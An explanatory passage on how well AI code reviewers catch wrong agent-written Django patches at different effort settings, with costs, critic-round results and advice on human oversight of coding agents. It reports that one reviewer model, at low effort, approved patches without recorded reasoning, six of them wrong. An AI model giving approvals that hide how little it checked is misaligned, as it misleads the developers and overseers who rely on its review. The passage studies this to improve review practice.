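An AI reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the effort setting its owner chooses. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models the same 90 agent-written patches to Django. Every patch had passed the ordinary tests, but Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed stricter tests. Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

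| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus gave a verdict with no recorded reasoning. It approved the patch every time, and six of those patches were wrong. A submitter could not tell from the approval that the reviewer had barely examined the patch.

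By the break-even formula, adding an Opus review at low effort would leave users worse off if submitters responded by letting through more than 1.5 times as many defects. At high effort, the threshold is 2.2 times. A low-effort review cost about 4 cents and a high-effort review about 12 cents, so choosing low effort saves a team very little. Medium effort cost about 9 cents and caught nearly as many wrong patches as high effort.

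These reviewers may be better than the table suggests. An AI model that classified the failures judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checked something the original bug report did not require. Excluding those leaves 23 wrong patches, too few to establish that high effort beats low. To avoid similar disputes, teams that plant defects should use only mistakes that everyone would agree are mistakes.

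When the models did reject a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stricter test checked, so the submitter would have known what to fix. Zhang and colleagues told their critics to approve a requirement only after running a test that showed it was met. A team could enforce this by having its harness discard any approval from a reviewer that ran no tests.

### Time and skill

Sending work back takes time, and the agent can run out of it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the critic correctly found that a program failed to clean up after a user canceled it, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair. A second round of review also had uneven results, raising Qwen3.7-Max's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

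Collecting all the findings before returning the work to the agent is cheaper than reviewing it in repeated rounds. The average success rate was 65.8% when the agent received four critics' findings together, compared with 66.1% for up to four rounds of review, and the single return cost 19% less.

In the standard version of the critic design, the harness accepted whatever the agent delivered after its one revision. Nobody checked whether the revision had broken something else, and the critic could not block the work. This may be acceptable for changes that a team can quickly undo. For riskier changes, someone who isn't under pressure to meet the deadline should check the revised version and decide whether to release it.

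Submitters may also lack the skill to check what they send. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its output. Having the agent write tests doesn't solve this, because the developer must then judge whether the tests check the right thing. A rule that makes these developers fully accountable could fail for the same reason as the "do it right the first time" campaigns in American companies.

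The LLVM project advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they fully understand, and forbids using AI on the easy problems it sets aside for them to learn from. It also gives the example of a change submitted with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimizations preserve a program's meaning. Such a proof is useful even if the submitter could not have found a mistake by reading the code. Few kinds of software have such a tool, so most inexperienced submitters will need a more skilled colleague to review the work with them before they submit it.
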